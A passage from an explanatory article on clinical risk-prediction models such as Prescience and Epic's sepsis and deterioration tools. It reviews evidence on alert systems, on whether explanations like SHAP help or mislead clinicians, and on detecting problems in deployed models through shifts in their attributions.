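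Five practising anaesthetists tested Prescience on replayed cases, 198 before surgery and 523 during it. For each case, they estimated how the patient's risk compared with a normal risk. Each anaesthetist saw Prescience's output for about half the cases and only the patient's data for the rest.

| AUROC | Before surgery | Next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthetists with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
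| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The anaesthetists predicted much better with Prescience than without it, but not as well as Prescience did on its own. When they departed from its estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The test can't show whether the explanations helped, because the anaesthetists never saw the risk estimate without them.

The cases were also not typical of everyday surgery. Hypoxaemia followed within five minutes in about a third of the real-time cases. The team deliberately chose cases that were hard to predict, such as a stable oxygen level that suddenly fell (University of Washington, 2018). Most moments in a real operating theatre are uneventful, so a larger share of the alerts would be false.

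#### The estimate of 30%

Lundberg and colleagues assumed that anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of hypoxaemic episodes while the patient's saturation is still at least 95%. Extrapolating from the replayed cases, they estimated that Prescience could raise this to 30%, which would mean anticipating about 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States. In its announcement, the university went further and spoke of helping doctors "anticipate and prevent" these episodes.

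The 15% is an assumption. Nobody measured prevention, because the replayed patients' operations were already over. An anaesthetist who anticipates a fall in oxygen may not be able to stop it, and a short fall may do no lasting harm. Lundberg and colleagues thought many episodes might be preventable because about 20% of the risk prediction came from drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control. But that 20% doesn't measure how many episodes were preventable. The model even linked high levels of inspired oxygen with more hypoxaemia, perhaps because anaesthetists give more oxygen to patients already in trouble.

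Lundberg and colleagues called for trials during live operations. Later research has continued to use old records, including a 2026 study of children by Baek, Park and colleagues, *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning*. But the review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* summarises a randomised trial of a warning system for low blood pressure. Patients spent a median of 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure when their anaesthetists had the system, compared with 32.7 minutes under standard care. The trial did not measure whether patients had fewer complications.

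### From a score to the bedside

On a ward, someone also has to receive the warning and be free to respond. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into Epic's electronic records software. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes how the software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments. Scores below 30 are green, scores from 30 to 59 are yellow, and higher scores are red.

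A red score sends a phone notification to the rapid response team, the critical care staff who attend patients in sudden decline. The software withholds it if the patient already receives intensive care, receives only comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, RWJBarnabas adjusted the system during a trial because it was oversensitive. It also chose to alert the response team instead of the patient's main doctor or bedside nurse. The group's chief medical officer told Southwick (2026), in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, that the team had to be available around the clock.

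An explanation would fit between the notification and the visit. Suppose a patient's score goes from 52 to 64. The notification might read: "Breathing rate up from 18 to 26 in two hours, needing more oxygen, last blood test eight hours ago." The responding nurse would know that the blood results are old, and she could ask the ward to repeat the breathing count while she is on her way. A sentence like this is probably more useful to her than a SHAP chart. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) makes the same suggestion for anaesthetists at work.

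At the bedside, she examines the patient and decides whether to call a doctor, order tests or move the patient. Azamfirei and colleagues think it's reasonable to reassess patients and watch them more closely after an alert, but that an alert shouldn't automatically lead to antibiotics or invasive procedures, because so many alerts are false.

The nurse should also write down what she found and when someone will check the patient again. This matters most when the software silences repeat alerts. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a system that updates its predictions every 20 minutes but, after an alert, pauses all notifications for that patient for six hours. The pause spares staff many repeat alerts, but if the nurse finds nothing wrong and the patient worsens two hours later, the system won't alert her again. The hospital can also use these notes to calculate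 its PPV and lead time, and to see which explanations accompanied alerts that were wrongly dismissed.

### Two versions of Epic's sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model missed most sepsis cases and still raised many false alarms. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), the cohort study behind the figures given earlier, compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations. The model raised alerts in 6,971 of them (18%) and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, missing 67%. Its PPV was 12%. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time. If an alert is useful only when it tells clinicians something they haven't acted on, about one alert in 38 was useful.

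Epic disputed the results. A researcher quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The definition also determines when sepsis begins, and therefore how early an alert is judged to be. Results also vary between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites evaluations of the first version with AUROCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83.

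One weakness of the model was its use of antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards gives no useful lead time. An attribution could have exposed this by listing "antibiotics ordered" first. A nurse would then know that the alert contained nothing new, and the data team would know that the model's predictions were partly based on doctors' suspicions.

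Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed its live predictions in 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

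| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV, counting each patient once | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before sepsis | 7.3 h | 10.3 h | 1.9 h | 4.2 h |
| Median lead time before clinicians acted | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |
| High scores per sepsis case within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

The second version beat the first at all four, and it often alerted before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. But the threshold score differed so much that one hospital can't simply copy another's. The last row shows why repeated scoring adds to the alert load. At Michigan, staff who responded to every high score would make 69 checks for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend silencing repeat alerts, and they examined an eight-hour pause.

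The lead times also need careful interpretation. At Emory, a quarter of the correct alerts came less than 45 minutes before sepsis. In Oregon, a quarter came more than 81 hours before, and an alert that early may have been unrelated to the infection that followed. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, and if they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases instead of 60%.

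The alerts may also have made the predictions look more accurate, because the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, and an alert can lead a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues tested the predictions but did not examine whether they helped patients.

### Alert systems followed by fewer deaths

Several other systems have been associated with better outcomes, although most of the studies can't show that the alerts caused them. Azamfirei and colleagues summarise a prospective study of the sepsis system TREWS, which included 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Response times were not randomised, though, and clinicians may have responded faster to some kinds of patients or on quieter days.

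ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* evaluated a digital sepsis alert in London and combined outcome data with research on how clinicians used it. It reports 14% lower hospital mortality among flagged patients, who were also 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. Getting antibiotics sooner is a plausible way the alert could have reduced deaths.

The RWJBarnabas study, published in 2026, compared 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals before and after the hospital group introduced its automatic notifications. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% and the share of stays with a rapid-response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

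The study compared patients before and after the notifications began, so it can't prove that they reduced deaths, though Pennic writes that it did. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after the researchers adjusted for differences in risk, so part of the drop came from a change in the patients. The adjusted figure amounts to about 3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, with about 12 more of every 100 getting a rapid-response visit. If the extra visits explained the whole drop, about one in four would have saved a life, which is hard to believe. Earlier visits to patients whom the team would have seen anyway may explain some of it. A senior author said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm," and the researchers also credit staff education and greater awareness.

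A stronger design, called regression discontinuity, compares patients just above an alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups are almost equally ill, but only the first triggers alerts. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this design on four general medicine units at one hospital, where an alert from the Epic Deterioration Index started a joint review by nurses and doctors. Among 9,938 patients, the alerts and reviews were associated with a 10.4-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a rapid-response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest. The design provides little evidence about patients far from the threshold. The outcome measure is also questionable because it counts a rapid-response call as a failure, while RWJBarnabas aimed to prompt such calls sooner.

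The best evidence comes from a trial of CONCERN, a warning system that looks for signs in nurses' records that they are worried about a patient. The trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. NEJM Journal Watch reports hospital mortality of 0.55% in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah, CONCERN also ran in the control units but did not notify anyone. The comparison therefore tests the notification and the response to it, separately from any merit of the prediction itself.

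### More to gain among the sickest patients

Alerts from a complex model may be worthwhile for only some of a hospital's patients. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a retrospective study in *The Lancet Digital Health* of about 2.1 million encounters at 15 Danish hospitals. The researchers compared a machine-learning model with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) for identifying patients who would die within 24 hours. NEWS adds up points for bedside measurements such as breathing rate and blood pressure.

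Across all patients, the model correctly identified at most 1.9 more per 10,000 than NEWS. The gain was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4 and 78.1 per 10,000 among those with 7 or more. A simplified NEWS, without blood pressure and temperature, did almost as well as the full score for low-risk patients but missed 60.2 more per 10,000 in the high-risk group.

Some of this contrast is inevitable because more deaths occur among high-risk patients, leaving more to predict. It doesn't mean the model ranks the sickest patients 87 times better, but the counts are the relevant measure for alert load. A hospital could keep a simple score for most patients and use the complex model where NEWS is already high. This would lose little accuracy, but it might not gain much lead time because staff already watch these patients closely. The study counted correct predictions and did not measure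 whether they saved lives.

Better prediction may not be the most useful improvement for the rest of the hospital either. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (2025), a review of attempts to improve the current version of NEWS, cites an evaluation in which the score matched or beat 36 others in 120 of 123 patient groups. The review reports the view that developers should now work on making the score easier to use and on its effect on patients' health.

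### Testing the explanation by itself

None of these studies isolates the effect of explanations. The Prescience test compared anaesthetists who had a risk score and its reasons with those who had neither. The CONCERN trial compared notification with no notification, and the RWJBarnabas study changed the alerts, the training and the response at about the same time. In surgery and anaesthesia, Wang and colleagues found no prospective trial that compared AI with explanations against the same AI without them. They also point out that clinicians readily use devices whose workings they can't see, such as pulse oximeters, when there is enough evidence that they help.

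A hospital could run the missing comparison much as it could for home visits, by adding an explanation to a random half of the alerts and keeping the response the same. It would record how long staff took to dismiss false alerts, how soon they took a first useful action on true ones, and how many true ones they dismissed. Staff might apply what they learned from the explained alerts to the others, so randomly assigning whole wards to receive explanations or not would give a clearer comparison.

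Wrong dismissals matter most and are the hardest to measure. If staff wrongly dismiss 10% of true alerts that come without explanations and 15% of those that come with them, a trial would need almost 700 true alerts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 16 true alerts per 1,000 patients, that takes about 86,000 patients, somewhat more than the CONCERN trial had. A trial could detect time saved on false alerts much sooner, because the same hospital produces 98 false alerts per 1,000 patients.

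## What professionals do when shown an explanation

Few hospitals have tested explanations on live patients, but researchers have often tested them on a screen. They show doctors a prediction with or without an explanation and record how the doctors respond. The findings seem to conflict, partly because the studies measure four different things:

| Measure | What it would mean for a nurse |
|---|---|
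| Understanding | She can say which input raised the score most |
| Liking | She prefers the screen with the explanation |
| Following | She changes her decision towards the system's advice |
| Deciding better | Her final decision is right more often |

A nurse can read the chart correctly, like it, and still make a mistake by following wrong advice from an AI system. This is called overreliance. Researchers can detect it only if some of the advice in their study is wrong and they know the right answers.

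### Understanding and liking

Clinicians seem able to read attribution charts. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) asked 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians to make eight assessments each with the tool, using real patients' data. The clinicians interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%), and in all 240 they said the values helped them understand how the algorithm had reached its result. All 30 preferred the screen with SHAP values to the one without.

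This answers the worry that such charts are too technical for a busy ward. But the study doesn't report treatment decisions or patient outcomes, or show whether the clinicians could spot a wrong result. A nurse can also read the chart correctly and still mistake a predictor for a cause. Watson and colleagues suggest that this transparency may make the tool more useful in practice, but that has not yet been tested.

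SHAP was also the favourite in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026), which interviewed 15 German heart-care professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. They saw three explanations of the same prediction, and most preferred SHAP for its graph. They valued a counterfactual because it suggested what could be done, and found a rule-like explanation called an anchor too superficial. Haas and colleagues caution that choosing a treatment from a counterfactual requires care. Counterfactuals may be the easiest of the three to misuse because they look the most like medical advice.

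People don't always use explanations they rate well. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical experts gave AI-generated explanations moderately good ratings but were reluctant to use them when explaining a decision to a colleague. They didn't know how reliable the explanations were or how certain the predictions were, and they found the explanations not specific enough to the case.

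Outside an experiment, staff can also ignore the explanation. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses (53%) regularly looked at the SHAP explanations in a system that planned their shifts. Nurses who looked more often were more satisfied, but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The study didn't test whether the nurses understood the explanations.

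### Following the advice

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) measured how much explanations change doctors' decisions. The 63 surgeons and physicians in the trial had all prescribed blood products before surgery. They made a decision about each test case, saw the system's advice and then decided again. The advice was the result alone, the result with SHAP values, or the result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation.

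The trial measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

Suppose a doctor first orders four units of blood and the system recommends two. A doctor who stays at four gives the recommendation a weight of 0, one who moves to three gives it a weight of 0.5, and one who moves to two gives it a weight of 1.

| Average weight of advice | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
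|---|---|---|---|
| All doctors | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Faculty (the most senior) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The clinical interpretation increased acceptance about as much as SHAP had. But the doctors never saw the interpretation without SHAP, so a sentence in plain medical language might have done as well by itself. The subgroups are small, and the differences among the surgical doctors could easily be due to chance.

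The formula doesn't include the right answer, so it measures acceptance of the advice but not accuracy. If the patient in the example needs four units, the doctor who moves from four to three has made the order worse but still gets a weight of 0.5. An explanation that made bad advice more persuasive would score well on this measure.

Explanations don't always increase acceptance. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. An AI suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without help. When the screen also showed which inputs had mattered most, the shift was 85 ml an hour.

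The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. Several doctors commented that the listed inputs made little physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion. They doubt that self-reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations for clinicians. A hospital that chose explanations by questionnaire could end up with ones that staff like but that don't affect their decisions.

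### Overreliance and the value of good advice

To separate good reliance from bad, researchers can record a doctor's answer before and after the advice and look only at cases where the doctor and the AI disagree and one of them is right. Schemmer and colleagues define two rates for this:

adoption of correct advice = cases the doctor corrects / cases where the doctor was wrong and the AI right

resistance to wrong advice = right answers the doctor keeps / cases where the doctor was right and the AI wrong

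Ideally both would be 100%. A doctor who always obeys the AI scores 100% and 0%, and a doctor who always ignores it scores 0% and 100%.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) applied these rates to an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of the 46 physicians first answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the assistant's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

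They adopted correct advice 64% of the time and resisted wrong advice 65% of the time. Those averages concealed a large difference between answers whose citations seemed to support them and answers whose citations didn't:

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

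The physicians had good reason to give weight to the citations, because the assistant was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found a supportive citation, compared with 66% when they didn't. But relying on citations left them with little defence against a wrong answer that came with a convincing source.

Whether the advice helps also depends on the assistant's accuracy. When a citation seemed to support the advice, physicians went from wrong to right in 77% of the cases where the assistant could correct them, and from right to wrong in 65% of the cases where it could mislead them. At these rates, the advice does more good than harm only if cases where it could correct physicians are at least 0.85 times as common as cases where it could mislead them. In the study, they were about five times as common. In a specialty where the assistant was less accurate, physicians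 who responded to its advice in the same way could end up with worse answers.

The figures for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign supportive citations at random. A physician who was already unsure may have judged a citation more generously, so some of the 15 who abandoned a right answer might have done so without the citation.

### Deciding better

The best summary of whether explanations improve decisions is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 experiments from 27 articles. In each experiment, separate groups used different kinds of support to make decisions that could be scored as right or wrong. Haag reports the effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the usual spread of individual scores.

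| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, AI with explanations would raise accuracy by about 8 points compared with no AI support. The explanations would account for little more than 1 of those points.

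Even the 1 point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Typical flaws were failing to say how participants were assigned to groups and excluding people after assignment. The gain from adding explanations was 0.05 in experiments with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The 0.05 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

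In the comparison with no support, by contrast, the effect was larger in experiments with a low risk of bias (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37), so weak studies don't seem to be inflating the benefit of the AI itself.

Attributions had an effect of 0.11 over AI alone, explanations by example 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Haag concludes that the type of explanation doesn't systematically affect performance. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, which includes both a useful gain and a harmful loss. The meta-analysis also covers only accuracy, so it doesn't measure any time that explanations save on false alarms.

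### Who is helped and who is misled

An average effect near zero can mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help when the AI is right and harm about as much when it is wrong. A dermatology study by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, found large effects in both directions among lay people. The study had nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

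In one study, participants looked at images of skin and got an AI prediction. Some saw only the prediction and its confidence level. Others also saw similar images, a heat map of the regions that mattered most, or a language model's explanation in plain words. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that with the language model's explanation, lay people's accuracy rose by 13.4% when the AI was right and fell by 21.1% when it was wrong. With only the prediction, their accuracy fell by 14.6% when the AI was wrong.

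If these are percentage points, explained advice raises lay people's accuracy overall as long as the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. The AI in the study was accurate enough for lay people to benefit on average. But they didn't get better at telling good advice from bad, and the explanations often made them more confident in wrong answers. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

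The physicians stayed accurate when the AI was wrong. Zewe writes that the prediction alone improved their accuracy most, by 25.8%, compared with 17.7% when a language model also explained it. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the explanations added no measurable accuracy. They did make physicians' confidence match their accuracy better, which can help a doctor know when to ask for a second opinion.

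Xu's explanation is that experienced doctors check the AI's reasons against what they already know, while beginners treat those reasons as part of the evidence. Medical students, who had some knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice more than physicians did. The comparison between physicians and lay people is less reliable because lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had to list the possible diagnoses for a skin condition.

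Experience doesn't reliably protect professionals from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

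#### Answering before seeing the advice

In the dermatology study, people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its opinion before forming their own. Zewe reports a suggested remedy of having users commit to a diagnosis before showing them what else to consider.

This precaution takes little effort, but it isn't enough. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues always answered first, and 15 of 23 still gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The precaution is also hard to apply to early warnings, because a nurse who gets a phone alert about a high-risk patient has already seen the AI's opinion. She could still examine the patient before opening the list of reasons, if the patient's condition allows.

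### What staff in Singapore lacked

Staff who use a risk score every day face different problems from doctors in experiments, who get a clear question and time to answer it. Thai (2026) describes these problems in a study of CARES-ML, a model that predicts whether a surgical patient will die within 30 days or need more than 24 hours in intensive care. Singapore General Hospital has used the model routinely since 2023. The study draws on interviews with 27 nurses and clinicians who had used it at the hospital's pre-admission centre.

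They thought CARES-ML promising for ambiguous cases but saw little value in it for routine ones. Their complaints fell into several groups:

- Nobody had made clear what to do in response to a score.
- The outputs were generic and added little to what staff already thought about the patient.
- Unclear roles and professional hierarchy left staff with little sense that the tool was theirs to act on.
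- Staff couldn't see what went into the score, and had little evidence that using it improved outcomes.

As a result, staff treated the score more as a procedure to complete than as part of caring for the patient. A fragmented screen and uneven training added to their work.

A SHAP chart would help reveal the hidden inputs and might make the output more specific. But a nurse still wouldn't know from it whether she may book an intensive-care bed or must first persuade an anaesthetist. If the model predicts a long intensive-care stay for a patient with weak kidneys, a more useful message might be: "High risk of intensive care, mainly because of kidney function. The anaesthetist decides by Thursday whether to reserve a bed." Only the reason, kidney function, comes from the explanation. The hospital has to agree on the action, the deadline and the person responsible.

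The interviews record what staff at one hospital thought, and the researchers chose the participants for their experience with the tool. Their opinions don't show that clearer instructions would improve care. But the complaints are plausible, and they fit the pattern in student advising, where predictions seemed to help most when someone had time to respond and a plan for doing so.

### Showing reliability instead of reasons

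In *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) argue that doctors mainly need to know how far to trust each piece of advice. They propose replacing the usual explanations with "reliability metadata" about both the system in general and the case at hand. Their examples are calibrated confidence scores, warnings that a patient is unlike those in the training data, and relevant reference cases.

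For the patient with a 34% risk of readmission, the screen might show this message: "Of patients with scores near this last year, 33% returned. The model has seen few patients on this drug." The nurse would learn that such scores are usually accurate but that this one deserves more doubt. A SHAP chart shows neither fact, and its bars look as neat for an unusual patient as for a typical one. The medical experts who hesitated to use AI explanations with colleagues had asked for this kind of information.

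The proposal appears in a letter, which contains an argument but no trial. Reliability information could also cause overreliance, because professionals may find it harder to reject a wrong prediction shown with 95% confidence than one shown without a number. Even with perfect calibration, predictions given 95% confidence are wrong one time in 20. The proposal also still relies partly on explanations, since reference cases are explanations by example, which had no clear effect on accuracy in Haag's analysis.

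### The case for keeping explanations

The strongest recent evidence for explanations comes from radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked alone. The others got advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

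Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who got the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who got the list.

Step-by-step reasoning didn't seem to make wrong advice more persuasive. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30% of the time and the plain version 31% of the time. When shown a list of alternatives, they followed the wrong top suggestion 80% of the time, which is surprising because such a list is meant to keep doctors from settling on one answer too soon.

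Part of the 7.2-point advantage may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It disappeared when they kept only cases where the model's accuracy was the same in every format, but this also removed cases where the advice could have made the most difference. The study is a good reason to keep testing explanations, but it doesn't overturn Haag's average.

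Explanations can also let a person apply knowledge the model lacks, which a reliability figure can't do. The Glasgow clinicians did this when they noticed an odd pattern in their readmission model. An experiment with tidy test cases may miss such benefits because they depend on someone with the right knowledge seeing the right detail.

Reliability information and explanations can appear on the same screen. Haas and colleagues recommend showing a quick overview first, with details for those who want them. The overview for the readmission nurse could show the score, how often such scores have been right, the agreed next step and who is responsible for it. The full attribution would be one tap away. But if only about half the staff open it, as with the nurses' shift planner, anything that could change the decision needs to be in the overview.

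## Detecting trouble in a deployed model from changes in its explanations

A nurse reads an attribution to learn about one patient. To reduce model risk, a hospital's data team can also compare this month's attributions for thousands of patients with last year's and check whether the model has begun to go wrong.

### Late outcomes and needless alarms

The most direct way to check a model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but outcomes take time. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month, and a software update on 1 March starts feeding its 30-day readmission model wrong data. Patients discharged on 31 March reach 30 days on 30 April, so the hospital doesn't have a full month of results until May. By then the model has scored about 2,000 patients on wrong data. The Glasgow team, whose model predicts death within 12 months, would have to wait a year. *Model Monitoring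 in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) focuses on the period after a model has made its predictions but before anyone knows whether they are right.

Outcomes can also mislead once staff act on the predictions. If a home visit keeps a high-risk patient out of hospital, the records show a high score and no readmission, as they would for a false alarm.

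The data team can check the inputs straight away. One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, compares two periods by the share of cases below each possible value of an input and finds the largest difference. But it treats every input alike, whether or not the model relies on it. If the hospital opens a clinic in a distant town, patients' average distance from the hospital will jump, and the team will get an alarm even if the model doesn't use distance.

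Testing inputs one at a time can also miss a change in how they occur together. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same research, simulated 50,000 cases with two independent inputs and 50,000 in which the inputs had a correlation of 0.2. The KS test found no difference in either input (p = 0.33 and p = 0.60). But the model had learned to multiply the two inputs, and its attributions did differ, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. Each input's attribution is half of the product, which averages 0 when the inputs are independent and 0.2 when they are correlated.

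### Explanation shift and its detector

For a model f and a case x, let S(f, x) be the list of attributions, one for each input. S(f, D) is the collection of these lists for a whole dataset D. Explanation shift occurs when

S(f, D_new) has a different distribution from S(f, D_ref)

D_ref is reference data from a period when the model worked, and D_new is data on recent cases. The definition doesn't use outcomes, so a hospital can apply it as soon as the model has scored the patients.

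Mougan and colleagues detect explanation shift as follows:

1. Set aside reference cases that played no part in training the model, because a model may fit its own training cases unusually well.
2. Calculate the attributions for these cases and label each list "reference".
3. Calculate the attributions for recent cases and label each list "new".
4. Train a second model, a classifier, on half of the lists to tell the two labels apart.
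5. Try the classifier on the other half and calculate its AUROC.
6. If the AUROC is clearly above 0.5, find out which attributions the classifier relied on.

At an AUROC of 0.5 the classifier does no better than chance, so there is no detectable shift, and at 1 it separates the two periods perfectly. If the classifier is a logistic regression, its coefficients show which inputs' attributions have changed.

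The team should use the same baseline for both periods. If the software compares recent patients with their own average, the explanations won't show part of the shift.

### Four changes and one linear model

In a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of an input is its weight times its distance from the average:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

Suppose the average patient has had one earlier admission, takes six medicines and lives 10 km away, and an invented readmission model calculates

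score = 15 + 4 × (admissions − 1) + 1 × (medicines − 6) + 0 × (distance − 10)

A patient with three earlier admissions and nine medicines gets 15 + 8 + 3 = 26%, wherever they live.

When the distant clinic opens, the average distance rises to 30 km. The attribution for distance is still zero (0 × 20), so there is no explanation shift.

Next, new pharmacy software lists every medicine twice, once by brand name and once by generic name. The average count of medicines rises from 6 to 12, and their average attribution rises from 0 to 6 points. If the original counts had a standard deviation of 4, the detector's AUROC would be about 0.75, and the classifier's largest coefficient would be the one for medicines.

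The mix of patients might also change, with the average number of earlier admissions falling from 1 to 0.5 and the average number of medicines rising from 6 to 8. The fall in admissions lowers the average score by 2 percentage points and the rise in medicines raises it by 2, so the average stays at 15%. A team that watched only the average score would miss the change, which shows up in the attributions for both inputs.

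Finally, a community nursing service closes and stops visiting patients after repeated admissions. Each earlier admission now adds 7 points of real risk instead of 4, so the patient with three admissions has a real risk of 35%. This is concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to the true outcome. The patient's record and the model's weights haven't changed, so the attribution for admissions is still 8 points and the score is still 26%. If the threshold is 30%, the hospital won't flag this patient.

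| Change | Inputs | Average score | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients live further away | Change | Same | Same |
| Software counts medicines twice | Change | Rises | Change for medicines |
| Fewer admissions, more medicines | Change | Same | Change for both |
| Nursing service closes | Same | Same | Same |

The same logic holds for more complex models. As long as the model and the baseline stay fixed, attributions depend only on the inputs, so their distribution can't change unless the inputs' distribution does. A perfect test of all the inputs together would therefore catch everything the detector catches. The detector is useful because it filters out changes the model ignores.

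Leaving them out is sometimes a mistake. If patients in the distant town have no doctor nearby, distance may now affect their real risk, but its attribution will still be zero. The method also can't reveal errors already in the reference data. The Glasgow team's readmission model had always counted its 90 days from the wrong date, so there would have been no shift to detect.

The detector is therefore suited to finding faulty data feeds and unfamiliar kinds of patients, if they affect inputs the model uses. It can't detect concept drift when the inputs stay the same.

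### How well the detector worked

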